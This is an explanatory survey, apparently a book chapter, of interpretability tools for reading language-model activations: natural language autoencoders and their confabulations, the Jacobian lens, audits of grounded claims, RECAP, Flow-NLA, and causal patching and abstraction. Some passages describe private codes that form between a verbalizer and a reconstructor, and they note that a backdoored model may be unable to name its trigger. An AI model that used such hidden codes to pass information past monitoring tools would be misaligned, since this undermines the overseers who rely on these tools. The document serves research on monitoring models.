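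The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt to write four or five short snippets about a vector, whose place in the prompt is marked by a special token. Normally, a token enters the first layer as its own list of numbers, called an embedding. Here, the activation h, multiplied by a constant, replaces the special token's embedding. The verbalizer then writes a text z, one token at a time.

The reconstructor sees only z. If h came from layer l, the reconstructor keeps just the first l layers of the model. It reads z inside a short fixed prompt, and a learned linear map with an offset converts its activation at the last token into a reconstruction, ĥ. Training minimises the average squared error

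L = E ‖h − ĥ‖²

over many activations and the texts that the verbalizer samples for them, with every activation first scaled to length 1.

A raw error is hard to interpret, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖².

Here h̄ is the average activation, and the denominator is the error from always returning h̄, whatever the text. An FVE of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than this baseline, and an FVE of 1 means its reconstruction is perfect.

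Suppose there are two activations, (1, 0) from a message by a Russian speaker and (0, 1) from a cheese recipe. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each activation to the average is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Early in training, the reconstructor turns the two descriptions into (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). Each squared error is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, so FVE = 1 − 0.32/0.5 = 0.36. Later it returns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), so each squared error falls to 0.18 and the FVE rises to 0.64.

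The score depends on the denominator. If we divided by the average squared length of the activations, which is 1 in this example, the early score would be 0.68 instead of 0.36 for the same texts and reconstructions. According to the model card for *nanoNLA gemma4 rl*, a small independent NLA, using another common baseline would raise its FVE by about 10 percentage points. The FVE also doesn't measure what share of the statements in a description are true.

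### Keeping the text readable

Copies of the original model can't do either job at first. The verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a token embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points, record the activation h at the last token, and ask Claude Opus 4.5 for a summary s of the truncated text. They then train the verbalizer to produce s from h and the reconstructor to produce h from s. After this stage the FVE is usually between 0.3 and 0.4.

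Opus 4.5 writes the summaries, under instructions to name the features that a language model would use to predict the next words. For a text about Korean history that breaks off at "Annals of the Jos", it wrote that the name of the Joseon dynasty has to be completed and that the passage is in the style of a formal chronicle. Opus 4.5 sees the text but never the activation, so the verbalizer starts out by imitating Opus 4.5's idea of what another model might be attending to. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The verbalizer keeps the format of the summaries, short paragraphs with topic headings, through the rest of training.

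After the warm start, the two halves train together. At each step the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation in a batch, and two separate updates follow:

- The reconstructor's update is ordinary regression. The descriptions are the inputs, the original activations are the targets, and one gradient step reduces the squared error.
- The verbalizer's update is reinforcement learning. The error can't pass back through the text as a gradient, because the verbalizer affects it only by which words it samples. Each description instead earns a reward of −‖h − ĥ‖², and training makes the words of high-scoring descriptions more likely.

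In the toy example, suppose the verbalizer writes two descriptions of (1, 0). The reconstructor turns the first into (0.7, 0.3) and the second into (0.6, 0.4), for rewards of −0.18 and −0.32. The first reward is 0.07 above their average of −0.25, so training makes the first description more likely and the second less likely. GRPO, the algorithm that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use for open models, compares descriptions within a group in this way. They found that the FVE rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, and the NLAs they evaluated reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

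This objective doesn't require the verbalizer to write in English. It could write "zq" for the Russian speaker's activation and "xv" for the recipe's, and the reconstructor could learn the code and score a perfect 1. Something similar happened in early experiments without the warm start, when some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE went up. With the warm start, the verbalizer's descriptions are readable from the beginning, but further training could still make them unreadable.

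A penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence discourages this. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains, it compares the verbalizer's current probabilities for the next token, p, with the probabilities q that it had after the warm start. The usual formula is

KL = Σ p log(p / q),

summed over all possible tokens. Suppose q gave "Russian" and "French" a probability of 0.5 each. Moving to 0.9 for "Russian" and 0.1 for "French" costs only 0.37. But if q gave "zq" a probability of 0.001, raising it to 0.9 costs about 5.9. The verbalizer can thus change its mind about the content fairly cheaply, while gibberish has to improve the reconstruction a great deal to be worth its cost. The penalty offers no protection against a fluent falsehood, since "French" was just as acceptable as "Russian" after the warm start.

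Even with both safeguards, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that writing quality fell steadily during training. To test whether the descriptions contained a hidden code, they paraphrased them, shuffled their parts or translated them into French before reconstruction. The FVE dropped only a little, which suggests that the reconstructor relies mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. Copying the input is another shortcut. Descriptions sometimes quote the input but can't reproduce all of it, because they have fewer than 500 tokens and the training activations come from longer texts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that either problem could still emerge with enough training.

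### Which representations a model can report

Some information may be hard for any of these tools to express. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) examines the related question of which parts of an activation Claude models can themselves put into words. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory in which a small store of information is available to many brain processes at once.

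Their tool is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table that records how much each number in a later activation changes when each number in an earlier one changes slightly. They compute such tables from layer l to the final layer and average them over about a thousand prompts to get one matrix, J. The lens then skips the layers in between:

lens(h) = softmax(W norm(J h)).

W is the matrix the model already uses to turn its final activation into token scores, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list at middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

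Each word in the vocabulary also gets a direction in activation space. Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the activations that can be built from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in activations and carries meaningful content only in layers from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the model.

To test whether this small part matters for reporting, they split the model's representation of a concept, such as a sport, into the part inside the J-space and the remainder. The J-space part held a median of 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. They then asked the model to think of an item from a category and name it, and swapped the representation of its choice for that of another item. Swapping only the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared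 with 5 per cent when they swapped only the much larger remainder at the same strength.

This result follows partly from the definition, because the lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output. The web-spinning prompt is better evidence, since the model never outputs the word "spider". Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 90 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, swapping the J-space part of that step changed the answer to match in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 28 per cent for swapping the rest.

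The model also uses information that it does not have ready to report. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. In another experiment, the model broke lines at about the right width without any numbers appearing in the lens, though numbers did appear when it was asked how long a line was. A tool that reads only the J-space would therefore have missed the line length while the model was using it to break lines.

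It is unclear whether trained verbalizers share this limit. An NLA's FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 is far above the J-space's 10 per cent, but this doesn't show that descriptions capture much more, because the two figures have different baselines and a reconstructor can infer a good deal that the text doesn't mention. If a description mentions a formal chronicle, for example, the reconstructor can also predict the chronicle's grammar. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model with a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off) could be unable to name the trigger even when other methods can detect it.

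### Needs, blind spots and costs

| Method | What it needs | What it can miss | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature labels | A trained dictionary and, usually, passages that activate each feature | Properties without a feature of their own; weaker activations | Training the dictionary and labelling every feature; reading is then cheap |
| Activation oracle | Questions with known answers for training, and a question for each use | Anything nobody asks about | About 10 GPU-hours of training for an 8-billion-parameter model |
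| NLA | A large body of text, and summaries for the warm start | Whatever the description leaves out; content at other layers | About 580 GPU-hours of joint training for a 27-billion-parameter model, then about 500 tokens per activation |
| Jacobian lens | The weights and about a thousand prompts | Concepts without a one-token name; relations between concepts | One matrix multiplication per layer for each reading |

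The training compute figures come from models of different sizes, so they give only a rough comparison. Karvonen and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter oracle in 90 hours on a somewhat newer chip, which is still much less compute than the NLA figure. The NLA figure covers only the stage after the warm start, when 16 processors took a day and a half to raise the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

Running an NLA also takes a lot of compute. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens of text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical. However, an NLA may not need to be retrained for every version of a model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reused NLAs on lightly fine-tuned versions of the models they were trained on, and the reconstructions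 became noticeably worse only for the largest model.

The Jacobian lens takes little compute, but its output is a list of single tokens. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses this by scoring whole phrases against the activation. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the three are related, but a sentence from an oracle or an NLA can. Gurnee and colleagues think such sentences carry a higher risk of invented content.

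The extra effort of training an NLA is easiest to justify when nobody knows what to ask. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that they would have thought of a question that led them to the Russian-speaker hypothesis. They also give more weight to an unprompted mention of Russian than to an oracle's "yes", because no question had suggested it. The advantage largely disappears for specific questions. When they turned verbalizers from several stages of NLA training into oracles, the one that had completed only the warm start sometimes did better than those with reinforcement learning. A simpler model, first trained to reproduce the preceding text, was often as good. But after two or three million training texts, some of the oracles made this simpler way tried to reproduce the text instead of answering the question.

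## Whether a statement is true of the activation it describes

An NLA that rebuilds activations accurately seems to deserve some trust. The argument for believing its descriptions has three steps:

1. The reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the description alone.
2. The description therefore carries the activation's information.
3. The statements in the description are therefore true of the activation.

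"True" here concerns content, not use: the activation has to hold the information that the description attributes to it.

### Why accurate reconstruction doesn't make a description true

Step 1 is a measurement, and an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 means it holds approximately. Step 2 is a weak claim, because the description only has to be informative to the reconstructor, which was trained alongside the verbalizer. Step 3 doesn't follow. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "French" for every activation from a Russian speaker and "Russian" for every activation from a French speaker. The reconstructor could learn to undo the swap, so the score would stay just as high even though every statement about these users' language would be false.

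Descriptions can also fail in less contrived ways. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026), Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld distinguish the words that identify an activation from the words that characterise it. In their example, a state is described as firing on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as "the model deciding to soften bad news". The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, deleting the second half of the description, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would hardly change the score. Even a clause that improves the score may be false, because the score measures only how close the reconstruction is to the activation. Šekrst and Geld compare this to a police line-up, where a witness's description can pick out the right suspect without establishing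 what the suspect did.

In an experiment that Denamganaï summarises, Michael Zhang and Alex Turner trained two NLAs on the same Qwen model, one with an ordinary warm start and one with a warm start made of implausible claims. The two NLAs' final FVEs were almost the same, at 0.70 and 0.68, but a judge model rated 7.6 per cent of the first NLA's claims as plausible and 0.7 per cent of the second's. Reconstruction therefore did little to favour plausible claims, though plausible claims aren't always true.

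Fraser-Taliente and colleagues never claimed that their objective ensures that descriptions are true. They acknowledge that it doesn't even require a description to be related in meaning to the activation, and they support each case study with another method, such as steering or a search of the training data. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge this, but they worry more about readers who know only Anthropic's announcement, which presented the method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text". A regulator who takes that phrase literally may treat a description as testimony.

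### Which claims tend to be true

A confabulation is a fluent claim in a description that is false of the input or the activation. False claims about the input are easy to count because researchers have the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions into claims and check each one. Claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about names, quotations and other details. For a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA's description named a source that the passage doesn't mention, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Most false claims, like this one, were at least related to the text.

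Repetition also suggests that a claim is true. The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that a claim made at the final token was more likely to be true if it had also appeared at earlier ones. But neighbouring activations share much of their content and the same verbalizer describes them all, so the repetitions are not independent evidence.

The reconstructor's error was a weak indicator of whether a single claim was true. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, deleting a true claim raised the error more, on average, than deleting a false one. Deleting a false claim related to the text also raised it more than deleting an unrelated false claim. Both differences were noisy. Šekrst and Geld attribute the ordering to closeness in topic, since true claims are usually the closest to the text and a false claim on the right topic still helps reconstruction.

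The tests for hidden codes fit that reading. Removing contradictions from the descriptions lowered FVE considerably, while paraphrasing did not. Two contradictory claims can't both be true, so some of the text that helps the reconstructor is probably false.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, though it should have fallen if reconstruction rewarded truth. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, retrained NLAs on three open models and found that confabulation increased as reconstruction improved. They also examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released, and their judge model rated between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims as unsupported or contradicted by the text.

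Those percentages don't measure how often the NLAs are wrong about activations, because an activation can encode a guess about the user that the text doesn't support.

### Measuring what the reconstruction depends on

One way to find out whether a particular claim contributes anything is to change it and rebuild the activation again. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, did this for an NLA that Anthropic had released for Qwen2.5-7B. The audit starts from a score for the whole description,

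r = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor),

where cos(ĥ, h) measures how closely the reconstruction and the activation agree in direction, and floor is the average agreement between reconstructions and the wrong activations. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The grounding of a claim c in a description z is the drop in this score when a false alternative replaces c and nothing else changes:

Δr(c) = r(z) − r(z with c changed).

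A claim counts as grounded if changing it lowers the description's score by more than a threshold τ. Suppose a description scores 0.84, and changing "probably Russian" to "probably Polish" lowers the score to 0.80. The drop is 0.04, so the claim is grounded at a threshold of 0.02 but not at 0.05.

The descriptions had a high average score of 0.84, but of the 1,517 specific claims that Dingeto audited, only 4.2 per cent were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1 per cent at 0.05 and 1.6 per cent at 0.10. The score evidently depended on the general subject of a description. It fell only to 0.75 when a model paraphrased the text, but to 0.04 when Dingeto masked the content words.

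The figure of about 2 per cent is a lower bound, because the score rises only slightly even when the information is present. In a control with topics known to be in the activation, a related test recovered the topic only 28 per cent of the time. If the audit missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true share at the middle threshold would be about 7.5 per cent (2.1 divided by 0.28). This estimate is rough because the control tested topics rather than the details tested in the audit.

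Many of the details were probably not in the activation. After correction for chance, linear probes recovered specific facts from single activations only about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the general subject. Any details in a verbalizer's output that are missing from the activation are guesses.

The result also depends on careful editing. The first model Dingeto used to change the claims made valid edits only 68 per cent of the time. It often rewrote the surrounding text too, which made grounding look about seven times as common as it was. The audit therefore used another model, whose edits were valid 99 per cent of the time.

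### Private codes

A grounded claim can still be false. To study this, Dingeto trained small language models on stories built from templates, so the correct value of every detail was known. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later she juggles and finds a bead. The activation came from a point after the compass but before the juggling. The NLA's description scored 0.94, but it put Mia at the market with a mirror and had her go on to paint and find a shell.

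| Word in the description | Correct word | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| market | forest | 0.10 |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| shell | bead | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depends a good deal on three of the false words and hardly at all on the one true word. It depends most on "paint," even though the activation can't contain the activity because the model hadn't yet read it. The word must convey something else between the two halves of the NLA. Dingeto calls false wording a private code when the reconstruction depends on it because of a convention that formed between the verbalizer and reconstructor during training. Private codes appeared in all five runs of the standard method.

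To check that the convention was private, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's output. For the details that carried codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent. True claims remained grounded, so the drop wasn't simply due to a worse reconstructor. The swap detects a code without anyone having to decode it.

These stories are much simpler than ordinary text, with 6 to 20 possible values for each detail. The results show that standard training can produce private codes, but not that the released NLAs contain them.

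### Training the model to be readable

Dingeto trained the released NLA's verbalizer to make grounded claims, using two different rewards. Both rewards rose, but the share of grounded claims in the audit did not change. The verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted. Choosing the best of several descriptions helped only slightly. When a judge of truth chose from five, the share of false claims fell from 75 to 69 per cent.

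Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, changes the model under study. During its training, small linear predictors read one layer and try to recover chosen content, such as whether a particular word occurred in the recent text. The model then minimises

L = L_text + w × L_content,

where L_text is the usual error in predicting the next token, L_content is the error of the linear predictors, and w sets the balance. The model thus learns to keep the chosen content in a form that a linear probe can read. Afterwards the researcher trains a fresh probe, since the original predictors might have developed a private code of their own with the model.

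In the template stories, this worked almost perfectly. Fresh probes recovered all the chosen content, new NLAs described it correctly, and no codes appeared. The model's prediction error rose by only 0.001 nats (the unit for error calculated with natural logarithms).

The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text. Keeping 64 chosen words readable raised the loss by about 0.010 nats, which Dingeto couldn't distinguish from zero, but keeping 512 readable raised it by 0.14 to 0.20. With 64 words, about 44 per cent of the words a new verbalizer named were in the text, compared with 6 per cent for an ordinary Pythia. The probe was more reliable than the verbalizer. Given a true and a false claim by the verbalizer, it rated the true one higher 96.5 per cent of the time, compared with 82.3 per cent without RECAP. When an adversary replaced true words with whichever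 false ones best preserved the reconstruction score, the probe still ranked 95 per cent of pairs correctly, while the probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

RECAP has to be applied throughout training. When Dingeto removed the linear predictors and continued training, most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps, although applying them at every tenth step preserved much of it. RECAP also protects only the chosen content. For the next 64 most common words, the probe did no better than on the ordinary model. This limits RECAP's use alongside an NLA, whose descriptions can include things nobody chose in advance. Nobody has yet tried RECAP on a model close to the size of those people use.

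### Telling a true description from a false one

NLA training compares each reconstruction with one activation and does not test whether another description of that activation would be more accurate. Denamganaï therefore distinguishes identification (telling which activation a description belongs to) from discrimination (telling a true description of an activation from a false one). An NLA could be perfect at identification and still fail at discrimination.

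The experiment used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and 40 real conversations with chatbots. For each conversation, the reconstructor turned several candidate descriptions into activations, and the candidate whose reconstruction was closest in direction to the real activation was selected. This setup favours the NLA, because the reconstructor was trained with the verbalizer and its output is compared with the real activation. A person reading the description would have neither that training nor access to the activation.

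When the competing descriptions came from other conversations, the correct one won all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had another model write competing descriptions that changed a single claim in the original, such as replacing "trademark" with "copyright" in a mention of trademark compliance. Against these, the original won only 60.2 per cent of the time. This result comes from 35 conversations, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points and a 95 per cent interval of 47.1 to 72.8 per cent, which includes chance.

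The geometry explains why one claim makes so little difference. The reconstruction was already about 22 degrees away from the real activation. Changing one token moved it by 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. At an exact right angle, the new error would be roughly

√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees,

which is only 0.06 degrees more than before. Denamganaï measured the same average increase for the one-claim rivals. Light paraphrases, which kept every claim, increased the error by 1.78 degrees. The reconstructor therefore reacted more strongly to harmless rewording than to a false claim.

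There may still be a weak signal of truth. Denamganaï also swapped single words without making sure that the change made anything false, and the originals beat those versions about half the time, the rate expected by chance. The originals beat versions with a real change of meaning somewhat more often, 60.2 per cent of the time, though the intervals overlap.

The experiment also assumes that the verbalizer's original description is true, which is doubtful. In the audit by Lek and colleagues, the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B had the highest share of unsupported or contradicted claims, 92.6 per cent. Some of Denamganaï's comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, in which case there is no reason to expect the reconstructor to favour the original. Its accuracy when the original claim is true could be higher than 60.2 per cent. Testing this would require repeating the experiment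 with claims already checked against the conversation.

Private codes don't seem to explain the poor result. Over 60 conversations, Denamganaï had an outside model rewrite the descriptions without changing their meaning. The median rewrite moved the reconstruction only 2.1 per cent as far as substituting another conversation's description. If the NLA had relied on a code in its choice of words, rewriting should have done much more damage. Putting the same words in a different order moved the reconstruction 15.2 per cent as far, so the reconstructor does depend on word order, but the one-claim rivals kept the word order unchanged. About 5 per cent of the rewrites did cause serious damage, and nothing in their text distinguished them from the others. The rewriting model also belonged to the same Qwen family as the NLA, so the two might share conventions from their earlier training.

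### Changing the training signal

The standard reward has another weakness, which Lek and colleagues demonstrate mathematically. A description usually fits many possible activations. If each has length 1 and their average is μ, the reconstructor's best single guess has an expected squared error of

2 − 2‖μ‖.

The reward therefore depends only on the average. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and a good description rules out the last two. The average is (0, 0) with or without the description, so the best possible error stays at 2, and halving the possibilities adds nothing to the reward.

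Flow-NLA instead gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description. The copy is x = ah + bε, where h is the activation, ε is random noise, and a² + b² = 1. The reconstructor predicts which part of x is noise. Suppose the true activation is (1, 0) and the noisy copy, after rescaling, lies at (0.55, 0.5). That is almost as close to (0, 1) as to (1, 0), so without the description the reconstructor would guess a point between them. The description rules out (0, 1), and the remaining alternative, (−1, 0), is far from the noisy copy. The reconstructor can then make a much better guess, and the verbalizer is rewarded for the information. The full reward sums the errors over many noise levels, because a nearly clean copy reveals the activation without the description, and when the copy is almost all noise, the reconstructor goes back to predicting the average.

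Lek and colleagues compared the two methods on three models. The table gives the percentage of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support.

| Model | Anthropic's released NLA | Standard method, retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3 | 72.8 |

The descriptions remained about as useful. A judge that saw only the description classified the source text almost equally well under both methods. On two of the three models, though, it was slightly worse with Flow-NLA descriptions at predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. Flow-NLA descriptions had fewer writing defects, such as contradictions and unfinished sentences.

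Flow-NLA improves on standard training mostly by preventing the share of unsupported claims from rising. Standard training raised that share by up to 11 percentage points, while Flow-NLA kept it near or below its level after the warm start. More than 60 per cent of claims were still unsupported with Flow-NLA. The new reward favours any text that helps to predict the activation, including false text, and Lek and colleagues state that it doesn't guarantee support from the source. They also caution that the runs differed in other ways, so they can't attribute the whole improvement to the new reward.

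### Testing a description claim by claim

Since a score for the whole description reveals so little about its parts, each claim needs a test of its own. The results above suggest the following procedure:

1. Split the description into single claims. Set aside any claim about what the activation does or what the model intends, because reconstruction can't test it.
2. Check claims about the input against the transcript, and mark those it contradicts as false. Keep claims that the transcript can't settle, since the activation may encode a guess.
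3. Sample new descriptions of the same activation and of its neighbours, and note whether the claim recurs.
4. Write several rivals that differ from the description only in this claim, and several paraphrases that keep it. Have a second model confirm that each edit did what it was supposed to do.
5. Score all the versions with a reconstructor that has never seen this verbalizer's output. Count the claim as grounded only if the rivals lower the score by more than the paraphrases do, and by more than edits that should make no difference.
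6. If labelled examples are available, train a fresh probe for the property and apply it to the activation.

The fifth step is demanding, and most claims will probably fail it. A claim that fails may still be true, like "Mia" in the template story, but the reconstruction score provides no support for it. A claim that is grounded under the original reconstructor but not under the independent one may be a private code. For a quicker first pass, an auditor can replace the claim's words with neutral filler instead of writing rivals. This method agreed almost perfectly with the full test in Dingeto's comparison.

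According to the invented description from the Russian transcript, the user was "probably Russian", the tone was confiding, and the next word would name a drink. Anyone can judge the tone by reading the message. The prediction about the next word is also easy to check against the probabilities the model assigned. Checking "probably Russian" requires the whole procedure. The auditor would see whether the claim recurs at nearby tokens, replace it with "probably Polish" and "probably French", and compare the scores under an independent reconstructor. A probe trained on conversations with users whose native language is known would provide evidence that doesn't depend on the NLA.

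## Whether the model uses what it encodes

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (a, b), and the model outputs a. A probe can read b perfectly, so the activation encodes b, but the model doesn't use it. If we change the activation from (3, 7) to (3, 100), the output is still 3.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a more deceptive example, a small network that has three hidden units and adds three numbers. One unit holds the sum of the first two numbers and another holds a copy of the third, so the network seems to add in two steps, and probes on these units would be perfectly accurate. But both units have output weights of zero, so the output comes entirely from the remaining unit, which adds all three numbers at once. The two-step explanation correctly describes what the two units encode but not how the network computes its output, so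 it is unfaithful in the sense used in this section.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Evidence of use comes from three common kinds of intervention. In ablation, a researcher runs the model on an input, then runs it again with one part's activation overwritten, and compares the outputs. The replacement can be zero, the part's average activation over many inputs, or its activation on a random input. If the output gets worse, the model needed that part for that input. Zero is a risky replacement because it can be far from the part's normal values. If a neuron's activation normally stays between 9 and 11, later layers have never received a zero from it, so the output may get worse because of the unusual value rather than the lost information.

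Activation patching copies a value from one run into another. For the subject-verb example, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on "The parents" (the clean input) and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The parent" (the corrupted input).
3. Run it on "The parent" again, but overwrite one part with the value saved in the first step.
4. Measure how much of the clean behaviour returns.

With m as the gap between the model's scores for "are" and "is", the result is

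score = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted).

If m is 4 on the clean input, −2 on the corrupted one and 1 after the patch, the score is 3/6 = 0.5. *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, from the online reference Mechanistic Validity, treats this score as evidence of necessity. It is better evidence of sufficiency, because it measures how much one restored part can achieve while everything else stays corrupted. To test necessity, the researcher has to put the corrupted value into the clean run.

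A part can pass one of these tests and fail the other. For example, two parts, p and q, might both equal 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. If the output is the larger of the two, restoring p alone returns the output to 1, so p is sufficient. But p isn't necessary, because q keeps the output at 1 when p is set to 0 in the clean run. If the output is the smaller of the two, p is necessary but not sufficient. A network with backup components behaves like the first case, so an ablation that has no effect doesn't prove that the part is unused.

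Steering adds a direction Δ to the activation, often the difference between the average activations for two groups of inputs. One common form is

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. With h = (3, 4), Δ = (0, 2) and α = 0.5, the model continues from (3, 6.5). If the output changes as predicted, a push in that direction is enough to produce the change. This says nothing about necessity, and a strong push can produce activations that never occur in normal use. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that for neural networks it may be more natural to consider only interventions that set parts to values the model actually produces. Patching a whole component satisfies this condition for that component, but steering usually doesn't.

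In the Russian transcript, a researcher could replace the activation just before "vodka" with one from a conversation with a French speaker. If the model then answered in French, the information at that token would be sufficient to set the language of the reply. If replacing it with an activation from a native English speaker's conversation stopped the Russian reply, the original activation would be necessary for that reply. However, an activation contains much more than a guess about the user's language, so neither result would show that the guess in particular was responsible.

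### Comparing a network with an algorithm

A single patch tests one part of a network, while causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes what the whole network does. Geiger and colleagues turned this theory into an experimental method. The researcher writes down an algorithm with named intermediate variables, assigns each variable to a place in the network (an alignment), and checks that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching place in the network.

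The check uses an interchange intervention, which needs a base input and a source input. The researcher runs the network on the source, saves the activation at the chosen place, and inserts it while the network processes the base. The algorithm undergoes the same operation: its variable takes the value it would have on the source, and everything else comes from the base. Over N such swaps, the interchange intervention accuracy is

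IIA = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[network's output after swap i = algorithm's output after swap i],

where 1[…] is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. When the base and the source are always the same input, nothing changes in the swap, and the formula gives the ordinary rate of agreement between network and algorithm.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, work through a task with four shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The answer is "true" if the shapes match within both the left pair and the right pair, or within neither. The natural algorithm computes whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair does, and compares the two results. There are 3⁴ = 81 inputs, so each intermediate variable has 81² = 6,561 possible pairs of base and source inputs. A network they built by hand to follow this algorithm agrees with it on every swap.

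An accuracy below 100 per cent needs a baseline. If all shapes are equally likely, the left pair matches a third of the time, so the base and the source agree on whether it matches with probability 1/9 + 4/9 = 5/9. In a network that solves the task, a swap that has no effect would therefore score 56 per cent.

In 2021, Geiger and colleagues applied the method to BERT, an early language model that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences contained words such as "every", "no" and "not". BERT answered 88 per cent of the hardest test items correctly, and the swaps showed that it partly followed a tree-shaped algorithm from formal logic. An older kind of network scored 46 per cent and showed no such structure. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) reports that researchers have since extended the method to large language models.

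Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that testing the wrong alignments can miss causal structure that is there, so a failed test doesn't prove the structure is absent. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even when a network and an algorithm agree exactly under matching interventions, the agreement may not show where the network represents each variable. A stricter form of the theory, constructive abstraction, requires a separate block of the network for each variable.

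### Choosing a swap that can tell hypotheses apart

Suppose a model adds three numbers, and a researcher claims that one node holds the sum of the first two. The researcher runs the model on the base input (1, 2, 3) but replaces the node's value with the one it takes on the source input (4, 5, 6). If the claim is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, and the researcher does get 12.

But if the node holds the sum of the last two numbers instead, the patch brings in 5 + 6, the model adds the 1 from the base input, and the output is again 12. A node that holds the sum of the first and third numbers gives 4 + 6 + 2, which is also 12. The experiment can't distinguish these hypotheses, even though its result matches the researcher's prediction.

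| The node holds the sum of | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 5, 7) | Source (4, 6, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first two numbers | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| the last two numbers | 12 | 13 | 15 |
| the first and third numbers | 12 | 13 | 14 |

An intervention can distinguish only between hypotheses that predict different results. With base (x, y, z) and source (x′, y′, z′), the first two hypotheses in this example predict x′ + y′ + z and x + y′ + z′, which are equal whenever x′ − x = z′ − z. From (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 6), both differences are 3, so this pair can't distinguish the two hypotheses. The source (4, 5, 7) distinguishes the researcher's claim from both rivals, and (4, 6, 8) distinguishes all three from one another.

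Geiger and colleagues illustrate their method with these two inputs, but they require the network and the algorithm to agree on every pair of inputs, which rules out the rival hypotheses. Testing random pairs would also rule them out quickly here, because with digits from 0 to 9 the first two hypotheses make the same prediction for only 6.7 per cent of pairs. The risk of accepting a wrong hypothesis is greater when a researcher picks a few striking examples by hand, or when the output is yes or no, since wrong hypotheses then often predict the right answer.

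*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) tests hypotheses like these on GPT-2 small, using sums of three numbers from 1 to 10. It compares three algorithms that each add a different pair first with one that adds all three numbers at once, and measures each one's interchange accuracy at every layer. The example illustrates a further complication, that an algorithm may be only partly faithful to the network.

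### Causal scrubbing

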